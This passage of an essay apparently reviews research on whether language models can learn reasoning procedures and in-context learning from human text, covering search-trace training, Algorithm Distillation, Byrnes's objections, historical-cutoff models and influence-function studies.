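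The reversed path contains the same numbers as the original, so the failure comes from their order. Published solutions often have this problem too, because authors arrange the steps to be easiest to check. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories do as well. An author may decide early on that a traitor is a double agent and then write the betrayal to fit, but the betrayal comes before the revelation in the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text or to very large models. Claude tends to choose a rhyme before writing the line, which suggests that large models can learn at least some planning that the order of the words hides.

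In a sequel, *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied tasks with many right answers. One example is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer needed a word connected with both shoes and spies before writing the question, but the reader sees that word last. In the artificial version, the researchers gave a model groups of three items from a hidden family tree, each listing two siblings and then their parent, and the model had to produce new correct groups.

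The model can easily predict the parent once it sees the siblings, so it has to learn which siblings go together pair by pair, instead of learning to choose a parent first and then two of its children. If every parent has 100 children, this takes about 100 times as many examples. The researchers measured the share of a model's outputs that were correct, new and different from each other. Training Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion weights, to predict several tokens at once made this share nearly five times as large on two of the four tasks. Models with ordinary training mostly repeated groups they had already seen. More data would reduce this failure, so it is milder than the one on the star graph.

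### Training on dead ends

None of the paths in these experiments contains a mistake. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether it helps to show a model mistakes too. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines some numbers by arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a small example, with the numbers 2, 3 and 5 and the target 10. Its search, in simplified form, goes like this:

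> 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10
>
> 3 + 10 = 13, no. 10 − 3 = 7, no. Go back.
>
> 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6
>
> 5 + 6 = 11, no. 6 − 5 = 1, no. Go back.
>
> 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5
>
> 5 + 5 = 10, yes.

The solution alone is just 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

Gandhi and colleagues used four numbers per problem, with targets from 10 to 100. They wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded every step the programs took on 500,000 problems. Only 57% of the searches succeeded. They trained one model on all of the records, including the failed searches, and an identical model on a direct, correct solution to every problem. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the model trained on solutions solved 25.73%, although the first model's training data contained far fewer correct solutions. The model trained on searches did not simply copy any one of the 12 programs. After some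 trial-and-error training, it solved about 4% of the problems that none of the programs had solved.

The comparison gave the model trained on searches an advantage, so it supports the omission objection less strongly than it seems to. That model could try dozens of combinations before it finished, while the model trained on solutions had only one attempt. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. They let the model trained on solutions make many separate attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right.

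On Countdown, the model trained on solutions now did consistently better than the model trained on searches. It usually needed fewer than ten attempts, far fewer than the search program that had produced the other model's training data. The model trained on searches tended to do poorly on the same problems as that program, and making it larger did not help, while models trained on solutions kept improving with size. The models trained on solutions had learned a more efficient way of playing that none of their examples demonstrated.

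Sudoku gave the opposite result. Qin and colleagues used hard puzzles with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, and the models trained on searches did better at every size. The researchers attributed this mainly to the number of moves a Sudoku solution requires. The training data was also better, because the Sudoku program solved about 98% of its puzzles, compared with 57% for the Countdown program. So whether training on searches helps or hurts may depend on how good the searches are.

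The models trained on solutions still saw every arithmetic step that led to the target, and their training data left out only the dead ends. They also relied on somebody else to pick out the successful attempt. That is easy in Countdown, but a mathematician with ten attempted proofs still has to find out which one works. A model trained on searches is at least trained to check its attempts.

### Steps that printed solutions leave unexplained

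A Countdown solution has only a few steps, so a model can get far with good guesses. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that difficult mathematics is different. For a routine algebra problem, the textbook shows the steps in the order a student would take them. For a hard problem $q$, they think the real process is

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a)$$

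where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the printed steps, $a$ is the answer, and $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are thoughts that never reach the page. They call these thoughts the "Meta Chain-of-Thought". The solver finishes them before writing the first line, so a model that learns to go straight from the question to $s_1$ has to make a leap that no mathematician made.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts with a finite set of points, no three of them in a line, and a straight line through one of them. The line turns clockwise about that point until it meets another, then turns about the new point, and so on. Contestants had to show that some starting position makes the line turn about every point infinitely often. The published solution takes a few sentences and no advanced mathematics, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants solved it.

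The solution begins with a line that has about half the points on each side. As the line turns, these numbers essentially stay the same. Each point also has some line through it that halves the set, and when the moving line reaches that line's direction, the two must coincide. But a reader cannot tell from the opening step why anyone would choose it. Like the number 88 in the star graph, that step makes sense only to someone who has already worked back from the goal. Xiang and colleagues say that the solution is all over the internet, but that almost nothing there covers the standard approaches contestants tried and why those fail.

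As evidence, they point out that OpenAI's o1 models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, beat other models by more on harder competition problems. The other models wrote solutions about as long as the ones people publish. This fits the argument, but o1 also used more computation on each problem and was trained differently, so the comparison can't show that the missing thoughts caused the gap.

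Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, tested more directly how unexplained choices affect a model. They trained models on a graph task in which the first step was a fork and the examples showed only the correct branch. The chance of solving a problem in one attempt kept rising during training. But for large $k$, pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, rose and then fell. By the end, the models were as confident when they took the wrong branch as when they took the right one, so further attempts mostly repeated the same mistake. When the researchers reversed the solutions, which removed the fork, the models became nearly perfect and stayed that way.

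The result was similar for school arithmetic. Half of the training solutions were in ordinary English and half were Python programs. When each problem came with only one kind of solution, pass@k eventually fell sharply. When each problem came with both, it hardly fell at all, although the overall mix was the same. Seeing two ways to solve the same problem apparently stops a model from treating the author's choice as the only option. The web has many alternative solutions to school problems and hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras' theorem, but it often has only one proof of a recent result.

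Models can learn from failed attempts. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) describes models learning to do computing tasks by typing commands. A model with 32 billion weights learned more from 2,500 failed attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 than from 8,100 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. The failed attempts still showed how to inspect a system, take an action and check the result. But a smaller model, with eight billion weights, scored 3.5% after training on DeepSeek's failures and 10.5% after training on a larger number of DeepSeek's successes. The larger model's result may also be partly due to DeepSeek's attempts being better training data in general, since the smaller model learned more from DeepSeek's successes than from Claude's.

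Researchers are also trying to teach models when to backtrack. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) pairs each failed line of reasoning with an instruction to go back. It starts with puzzles one step from completion and gradually moves the starting point further from the solution, so the model never has to learn a long search all at once.

### Procedures that models found for themselves

Models sometimes discover a procedure from results alone. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained about 30% of the possible sums, with answers but no working. The model first memorized these sums and failed on the rest. Much later in training, it got nearly all the others right. The researchers analyzed its computation and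 found that it represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation, using trigonometric identities.

No example had suggested this method. The main difference from parity is probably that training could build the method gradually. Nanda and colleagues saw the circular method developing inside the network well before its answers to new sums improved, whereas a parity learner that has found three of the four positions it needs still does no better than guessing.

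Easy problems can help a model learn a harder procedure in the same way. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a simple transformer that must trace a route through a graph. They proved that trial-and-error training, with rewards only for the final answer, leads it to move through the graph one point at a time. But learning becomes infeasible if too few of the training problems can be solved in only a few steps.

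Written steps can also help for reasons unrelated to their content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to write a row of dots before answering. On two artificial tasks, these models solved problems that were too hard for models that answered immediately, because each extra token gives a transformer more computation. However, the models learned to use the dots only with carefully designed training that included examples with real steps written out.

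In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained models on mazes, each paired with a record of a program searching for the way out. They trained other models with each maze paired with a record from a different maze. These models solved about as many mazes as the first group, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds. Nagarajan and colleagues found that putting random characters in front of each training example made their models' outputs more varied, though they do not know why.

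These findings make it harder to conclude that a model learned the procedure in the steps just because the steps helped. Some of the benefit in *Stream of Search* may have come from writing more before answering. The content of the steps more clearly matters for parity, because each step shows the learner which digits count, and a row of dots would not.

### From artificial tasks to the web

The web mixes bare results with worked steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* examines parity when only a small share of the training examples show the steps. After training on prediction alone, the model mostly guesses the answer immediately, because most of its examples give only the answer. But it also learns from the rare worked examples how to write out the steps, and later training with rewards can make it do so more often. A skill can therefore be in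 the weights even if the model seldom uses it.

Text also helps because a model may have learned a skipped step from another page, which the artificial tasks rule out. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a model might solve their star graph if it had seen other path-finding problems worked step by step. In Malach's terms, knowing more procedures narrows the gaps. A model that has learned algebra from a million worked exercises can learn from a proof that skips the algebra.

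Researchers also designed parity and the star graph so that a nearly correct procedure gets no credit, but for most of what people write about, partial understanding improves prediction. For example, a model that half understands cooking predicts recipes better than one that understands nothing about it. I therefore expect web text to teach the routine procedures of most fields, including many that no single page describes in full.

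Searching for a new proof is much closer to the artificial tasks. A proof often states its decisive idea in the first line without explanation, half of that idea may be useless without the rest, and there may be only one published solution to learn from. Knowing more mathematics narrows this gap too, but the contestants who failed at the windmill problem already knew all the mathematics in its solution.

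## Whether a model can learn from text how to learn

A contestant who failed the windmill problem could spend a year on similar problems and get better at geometry. Even if human text contained every problem-solving procedure people have ever used, and a model extracted them all, the model might still lack the contestant's ability to improve, and especially to form concepts that nobody had taught her. Benson-Tilsen defines general intelligence by this ability, so he could grant that text teaches every known procedure and still think an essential idea was missing.

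A model's weights stay fixed after training, so from then on it can learn only from its input. The hypothesis can therefore be true only if pretraining produces a good in-context learner, even though hardly any text describes one.

### How prediction produces a learner

No book explains how to adjust your guesses about the next word partway through a document. Pretraining produces this ability anyway, because documents differ and the start of each one is evidence about the rest. If $d$ is the kind of document, the best prediction is

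$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{so far}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{so far})\; p(\text{next} \mid d, \text{so far})$$

Suppose half the writers in the training data are British and half American, and each uses the spelling of their own country 98% of the time. At the start of a document, "favour" and "favor" are equally likely. If the writer has already used "colour", the chance of "favour" rises to 96%. A model that ignores the earlier word has a loss of 1 bit on the later one, while a model that uses it has an average loss of about 0.24 bits. In nearly every document, a model can lower its loss in the same way by using earlier names, the layout or the author's habits. Training can therefore build up the ability to use earlier text a little at a time, which it could not do with parity.

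*N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) describes one part of a transformer, the induction head, as central to in-context learning. Suppose an article has mentioned "Dr. Okonkwo" and now reaches "Dr." again. An earlier layer has already marked each token with the one before it, so "Okonkwo" is marked as following "Dr." The induction head finds that mark and makes "Okonkwo" more likely as the next word. This works even if the name never appeared in the training data.

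Transformers can also do something closer to gradient descent in context, as Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022. Suppose the input says that 1 goes with 2 and that 2 goes with 4, and then asks about 3. A program could start with the rule $\hat{y} = wx$ and $w = 0$, then take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce its squared error on the two examples. Its prediction for a new $x$ would be

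$$\hat{y} = \eta\,(y_1 x_1 x + y_2 x_2 x)$$

With $\eta = 0.2$, the answer for 3 is 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. A simple attention layer can compute this sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input, then uses the results to weight the earlier outputs. This is equivalent to a training step, but the network's own weights don't change.

So training on text can produce a learning algorithm that the text never describes. But in the spelling example, the model had already learned both spellings and only had to select one. Forming a new concept would mean adding an option that wasn't there before. Zisman and colleagues also point out that a model may acquire in-context learning and then lose it as training continues, because it comes to rely on what is stored in its weights.

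### Training on whole histories of learning

A more direct approach is to train a model on the records of other learners as they improve. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, began with ordinary reinforcement learning programs, whose weights changed as they practiced. Each program learned a single task from scratch, and the researchers saved everything it saw and did, from its first random moves to expert play. They then trained a transformer on these records by minimizing

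$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the task, $a_t$ is the learner's action at step $t$, $o_t$ is what it observed at that step, and $h_{t-1}$ is the history up to then. This is next-token prediction with actions instead of words. Because each learner improved over time, a model that predicts the learner's next action well has to predict play slightly better than the most recent play in the history.

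One set of tasks took place in a dark room with 9 × 9 squares. The player knows its own position but can't see the goal square, and it gets a reward only for standing on it. After 20 moves it returns to the center and tries again, with the goal in the same place. In a harder version, the player has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Since each can be on any of the 81 squares, there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. The transformer trained on fewer than 2,000 of them.

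Laskin and colleagues trained a comparison model in the same way, but only on records of expert behavior. They then gave both models new tasks, without demonstrations or changes to their weights. The model trained on learning histories explored, found the rewards and became nearly perfect, even on combinations of key and door it had never seen. The model trained on experts failed to explore or improve in most of the tests. The researchers also filled both models' inputs with records of mediocre play in the dark room. The expert-trained model kept playing at about that level, while the history-trained model improved to near perfection.

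The history-trained model improved in fewer attempts than the programs it had learned from, although those programs eventually scored slightly higher. It needed two to four previous attempts in its input to learn well, and it did not improve at all when the input covered much less than one attempt.

This result offers some support for the hypothesis, because it shows that a model trained only to predict records of learning can then learn with its weights fixed. It also offers some support for the omission objection, because training on records of experts' finished skill was not enough. Published work resembles the expert records much more than the learning histories, and Laskin and colleagues had to create 2,000 complete histories for very simple tasks.

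The blog post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* gives reasons to doubt that the transformer learned a learning algorithm in any interesting sense. All the dark-room tasks are nearly the same. A player could do well by returning to the place where an earlier attempt earned a reward, or wandering around if none had. This strategy would be useless for almost anything else. According to the post, a convincing test would be whether a model trained only to find a goal in the dark room could learn to collect keys and unlock boxes.

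This explanation is plausible, and it also accounts for the failure of the expert-trained model. Experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do when an attempt earns nothing. But another experiment is harder to explain this way. Laskin and colleagues also trained a model on records of choosing among ten options with unknown payoffs. The good options were usually odd-numbered in training and even-numbered in the test, yet the model adapted nearly as well as the algorithm it had imitated. It had evidently learned to respond to payoffs, though "repeat what worked" is still a simple rule. Even if the skeptical reading is right, the model needed examples of failure to learn when to change course.

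Later researchers have reduced the amount of data the method needs. According to Zisman and colleagues, the original method needs 2,048 combinations of key and door to learn that task well. They built induction heads into the network from the start and got nearly perfect play from 100 combinations, with about 27 times less data. But in the simpler dark room, neither their model nor the original could handle new goals after training on only 10 goals. A model apparently needs many varied examples of learning before it acquires a general way of learning.

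Researchers have also tried to fake the histories. They take an expert player and make its moves random, then gradually reduce the randomness so that it appears to improve. Zisman and colleagues used this method successfully in tasks with camera images. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that it worked poorly in a dark room task with penalties for unsafe moves, where the trained model failed in unfamiliar versions. Its explanation is that the artificial records don't show how real learning proceeds. If so, invented accounts of how people discovered things may have the same weakness, because their writers also start from the finished result.

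Long histories require a lot of computation because a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length. *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) repeatedly compresses the older part of the history into a memory of fixed size, and generally matched or beat the original method with a much shorter input. The tests have changed less than the methods. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still used the dark room, alongside other navigation tasks.

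### Imitating a learner whose weights change

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argued in March 2026 that imitation can't produce a real learner at any practical scale. One of his examples of a real learner is the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games on its own. It starts with random weights and changes them as it plays, so later learning builds on earlier learning. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate one of these programs as it learns the game Breakout over a million rounds, and developers then freeze the transformer's weights. Byrnes thinks the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of using better strategies than any in its training data.

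The Q-network stores what it has learned in its weights. To imitate its progress, the frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effects of millions of changes to those weights using only its own temporary activations. Byrnes accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could consider every possible program and would eventually find the Q-network's. But training a transformer can find only what a transformer can compute. He concludes that the only practical way to learn what a large learning algorithm does after millions of steps is to run it, and that a system that does so is no longer an imitator.

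Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He expects language models to imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a known subject. But he doesn't think models can imitate the learning itself well enough to match someone who spends years building a new field. He allows that models might match what a group of human geniuses could do in one minute, since people form few new concepts in so short a time.

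Byrnes is therefore unimpressed by Algorithm Distillation. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat the final opponent in a video game and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn. In the comments on his argument, he proposed a better experiment, in which researchers would cut off the training records before the original learner had finished improving, then see whether the imitator went on to discover the better strategies by itself.

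One commenter reported something like this on a very small scale. A simple recurrent network was trained on 50-step records of an algorithm for choosing among options with unknown rewards, and it kept learning correctly until step 100. But that algorithm only has to track how often it tried each option and how much reward each one gave. A network can easily hold those few numbers in its activity, whereas a Q-network changes millions of weights.

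### The linear algebra experiment

Byrnes illustrates the problem with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. Developers remove the subject, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data. They then train the model, freeze its weights and put linear algebra textbooks in its input. Byrnes asks whether the model could answer hard questions that the textbooks don't answer, and develop the subject further.

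Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. To understand a sentence about eigenvectors, a reader must understand matrix multiplication, and before that, what a matrix is. The model must work through all of this in a fixed number of layers before it produces its next token. It can write notes, but it must read them with the same weights as before. Byrnes sees the notes as just more textbook, which the model reads each time "with fresh eyes". A student, by contrast, changes as she reads, so after a few weeks she understands sentences that once meant nothing to her.

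Byrnes thinks records of the discovery process would not help either. He expects the model to fail just as badly if its input included the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create the subject in the 19th century. This view goes further than the omission objection, because it implies that publishing every false start in the history of mathematics would still not give a frozen model the ability to learn like a mathematician.

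The most persistent reply in the comments is that notes extend the chain of computation. Information in a transformer can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one while the model is producing a single token. But once the model has written down a result, the first layers can process it on the next pass. The model might spend thousands of tokens working out what a matrix is, summarize the result in a sentence, and use that sentence to start learning about eigenvectors. Trial-and-error training could also reward the model for writing notes that it can easily use later. It might learn to invent analogies that help it understand, try several explanations, and notice when one hasn't helped. The commenter agreed that models were bad at this in early 2026 and wasn't sure that pretraining would ever build the necessary circuitry.

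Byrnes answers that no textbook, including one the model writes for itself, could explain eigenvectors to it in a single pass. He also grants that a model with enough room for notes could in principle imitate any computer, following each step without understanding the whole. So the limit on layers alone doesn't prove that learning from notes is impossible. The argument depends on whether a model can compress a new concept into a form its early layers can use right away, and do so again for each concept that builds on the last. Byrnes gives good reasons to expect this to be hard.

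Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. In the closest one, from 2024, Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language that fewer than 200 people speak and that hardly appears online. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues tested other models on different parts of the grammar book. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2025), they report that nearly all the benefit came from the book's example sentences. The models did learn something new from their input, but they made little use of the book's explanations, as Byrnes would expect.

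Other limits appear when a model has to keep learning for longer. Researchers have tested this by turning common language-model tests into sequences in which new subjects arrive and old facts go out of date. Methods that only revised the model's instructions adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the input saved computation but didn't make models much better at learning. Trial-and-error training that kept changing the weights was best at replacing outdated facts, though unreliable rewards could disrupt it.

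Byrnes also cites how much companies spend on training data, which suggests to him that models understand concepts mainly through pretraining. He adds that mathematicians had not seen models come up with useful new conceptual frameworks, but he wrote this before the mathematical discoveries of late 2026.

His argument applies only while a model's weights stay fixed, and developers can change them. One commenter suggested letting a model learn something in context, having it write training examples that contain what it learned, and then training its successor on them. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could keep inventing useful concepts this way. He expects someone to invent a system that keeps learning as people do, but thinks it will work through code that updates the weights. If he is right, training on human text would not be enough to supply the missing learning algorithm,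 and AI researchers would have to provide it.

### Models that stop in the past

Developers can leave a century of knowledge out of the training data instead of one subject. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls this the Einstein Test. David Benrimoh of McGill University co-wrote a separate proposal with the same name, on whether AI can rediscover past breakthroughs.

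By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and argued that the effects of gravity are locally indistinguishable from those of acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's law. The system would have these results to work with, but it would still have to connect them and find equations that relate matter to the curvature of space and time.

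Tom Zahavy, an AI researcher, thinks language models lack the ability to make this kind of leap. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, he accepts that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, and that models can choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that no existing text describes. On this view, a model that passed the test with help from well-chosen hints would show only that it could do the easier part.

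Several groups have trained models with historical cutoffs, though none of these is a full version of Hassabis's test. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model with 3.3 billion weights that Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He removed references to later physics, then gave the model observations from experiments that had led to quantum theory and relativity. Hla reported that the model was too small to reason well, though it occasionally produced something close to the right idea, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy. This is weak evidence of discovery, because Hla had already picked out the observations that mattered from everything else that puzzled physicists in 1900.

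Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?* describes Talkie-1930, a larger model with 13 billion weights. Alec Radford, David Duvenaud, Nick Levine and their team trained it on English text published before 1931. They measured the probability it assigned to descriptions of later events and compared it with a matching model trained on modern text.

The researchers also tested whether Talkie could write computer programs, which is close to Byrnes's experiment because digital computers did not exist in 1930. They put a few example programs in the input and asked for a new one. Talkie did far worse than its modern twin, and its correct answers were very short programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. That is a sensible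 inference about something its training data never mentioned, but contributing to programming would require a much deeper understanding of it.

If a model like this failed the Einstein Test, that would be weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the model may have had too little training text. Hla's 22 billion tokens are a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers use for leading models. AI Paper Delta's *History LLMs* describes a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens from before the First World War, which is still far too little for a fair comparison. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train a model as capable as today's best.

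Success would also need careful checking. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date. Talkie's developers found that some knowledge of later events had slipped through their filters. If even one page about curved space-time got into the training data, the model could reproduce the idea without discovering it.

### What evolution could select for

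People start learning with brains shaped by evolution rather than with random weights. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that natural selection could act on the effects of a small genetic change over a whole lifetime. It could therefore favor a mutation whether it affected thoughts that last half a second or projects that last five years.

AI training mostly rewards much shorter activities. When Benson-Tilsen made the comparison in 2025, a typical training task was brief and had a clear measure of success. Developers also test new ideas in small training runs before they pay for a large one, so they tend to notice problems that show up quickly. Benson-Tilsen grants that fast feedback has advantages, and he expects people to create general intelligence about a million times faster than evolution did. But he also expects them to pursue the easiest gains first and produce systems that are unusually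 strong at short tasks and weak at developing understanding slowly. Models that can now do a full day's programming work have narrowed this gap, though a day is still very short compared with an education.

Demski agreed with all of this. The BabyLM results he cites concern a separate complaint, about how much data models need. He once thought transformers could not represent human concepts properly and had to memorize many cases where a person would learn one generalization. He gave up that view when some BabyLM entries matched GPT-2 through changes to the network and repeated training on the same text. He now thinks a well-funded attempt might reach the level of GPT-4 or higher.

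The contest's main track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, while GPT-2 learned from several billion. The entries therefore show that much of GPT-2's training data was unnecessary, and that a network can learn a language from a human-sized amount of text without inheriting anything from evolution. But the contest mostly tests grammar and language understanding, so good results are only weak evidence about whether a network can form new concepts.

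It would take much more to disprove Benson-Tilsen's own prediction. He doubts that a model could match the leading models of 2025 if it were trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40. If that person has read 3,000 books of 100,000 words each, the model would get 3 billion words. That is 30 times the BabyLM limit but less than a thousandth of what developers use to train a leading model.

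## Whether models' reasoning comes from text or from trial and error

Leading models go through trial-and-error training after pretraining, so a finished model that checks its work or gives up on a bad approach may have learned to do so from something people wrote or from its own rewarded attempts. The hypothesis requires that the model learned this from the text. Researchers have looked for the source by tracing a model's answers back to particular documents and by comparing models before and after trial-and-error training.

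### Which documents matter

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents contributed to a model's answers. The direct method would be to remove one document, train the model again and see how its answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that 5 million times, so they used an approximation:

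$$I(x) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x, \theta)$$

Here $x$ is a document, $L$ is the model's loss on it, and $f$ is the log-probability of the model's answer to a question. Each $\nabla_\theta$ lists how a quantity responds to a small change in each weight. Training on a document changes the weights to lower the loss on it, and the formula estimates how much the same change raises the log-probability of the answer. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss on all the training data rises as the weights change, so changes that would worsen the model's other predictions count for less.

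The researchers studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Neither had been trained by trial and error. For each model, they used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. For each question, they then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer.

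| Answer found in the top 500 documents | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

Some of the missing answers were in the data. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found documents that worked out one of the steps, but these documents ranked below the top 500. The influential documents more often showed the method. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that calculates the slope and an exam question that asks for the formula. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed.

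This is good evidence that the models learned a method from text instead of looking up answers. But the method for finding a slope is in thousands of textbooks, so the omission objection doesn't apply to it. The 5 million documents were also just a sample of the training data, and rarer documents outside it may have mattered more, though Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic.

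### "Okay" and "chicken"

A base model may be able to reason through a problem and still not do it. Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026) that choosing the first two tokens of the model's answer can be enough to make it do so. They tested Olmo-3-7B, a model with seven billion weights and public training data, on 500 competition problems. On its own, it got 42% right. When the researchers started its answers with a period and a blank line, followed by "Okay", it got 78% right. A version that had been through trial-and-error training got 75%. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%.

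The word "Okay" contains no hint about the problem, and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, but the opening changed the kind of text the model wrote next. Phrases such as "let me double-check" appeared in 97% of the answers that began with "Okay", but in only 5% of those that began with "To". The answers also got longer, but length alone didn't explain the improvement, because some other openings led to answers twice as long and lowered the score. Trial-and-error training had raised the probability that the model would begin with "Okay" by itself from 14% to 65%.

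Wang and colleagues traced the effect to mid-training, when developers continue next-token prediction on a smaller, carefully chosen body of text. Olmo's mid-training data includes worked solutions written by other models, and 83% of these solutions begin with "Okay". To test whether the word mattered, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data and reran a shortened version of mid-training. Answers that began with "Chicken" were right 37.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the original data. When its answer to a factoring problem began with "Chicken", the model trained on the original data made up a different problem, about chicken nuggets.

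So this base model could already reason before it had any trial-and-error training, and it learned to do so by predicting text. But other models wrote most of the reasoning in that text, and such models have usually had trial-and-error training themselves. A recent base model may therefore have picked up what another model learned from rewards, so it is risky to assume that it learned all its abilities from people.

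Human text may still have played some part. The "Okay" opening helped Olmo even before mid-training, although recent web pages also contain plenty of model-written text. None of the openings tested on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, was effective.

### Checking, backtracking and working backward

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for the habits a model needs before trial and error can improve it. They trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identically on Countdown, the number game that researchers had earlier used to compare training on searches with training on solutions. Both models have about three billion weights and started with low scores. After 250 updates to their weights, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

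The researchers counted how often each model used four habits. Suppose the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4, and the target is 32. Checking means comparing a result with the target, such as seeing that 33 is too high. Backtracking means dropping that attempt and trying another. Setting a subgoal might mean deciding to make 8 first. Working backward means starting from 32, noticing that it is 8 × 4, and looking for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers, which leads to (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen did all four more often than Llama before the training began.

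Gandhi and colleagues then showed Llama some examples of the habits, written by another model, before repeating the training. Llama now did as well as Qwen or better at the game. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well if they contained the habits, while meaningless filler of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%.

The researchers looked for these habits in 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web pages and found that checking and backtracking were uncommon. They selected pages that contained the habits and had a model rewrite these pages as questions, thoughts and answers. After Llama trained on 8.3 million tokens of this material, roughly the length of 60 books, it improved through trial and error about as much as Qwen. Pages without the habits, rewritten in the same format, helped little.

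This supports the hypothesis more directly than the experiment with "Okay", because the pages came from the web and the researchers selected them by content. Human mathematical writing apparently contains useful habits, but so sparsely that a model may not pick them up without help. However, the model that rewrote the pages may have made the habits clearer. All four habits are also general advice of the kind Pólya gave his students. Knowing when to backtrack saves a mathematician time, but she still has to think of something else to try.

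### One success in 1,024 attempts

If a base model already has a procedure but rarely uses it, it should succeed occasionally when it tries a problem many times. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time will almost always fail on a single attempt, but it has about an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts, because the chance that they all fail is $0.998^{1024}$, or about 13%. If later training raises its success rate to 50%, the model becomes far more useful in practice, but it could already find a solution before that training.

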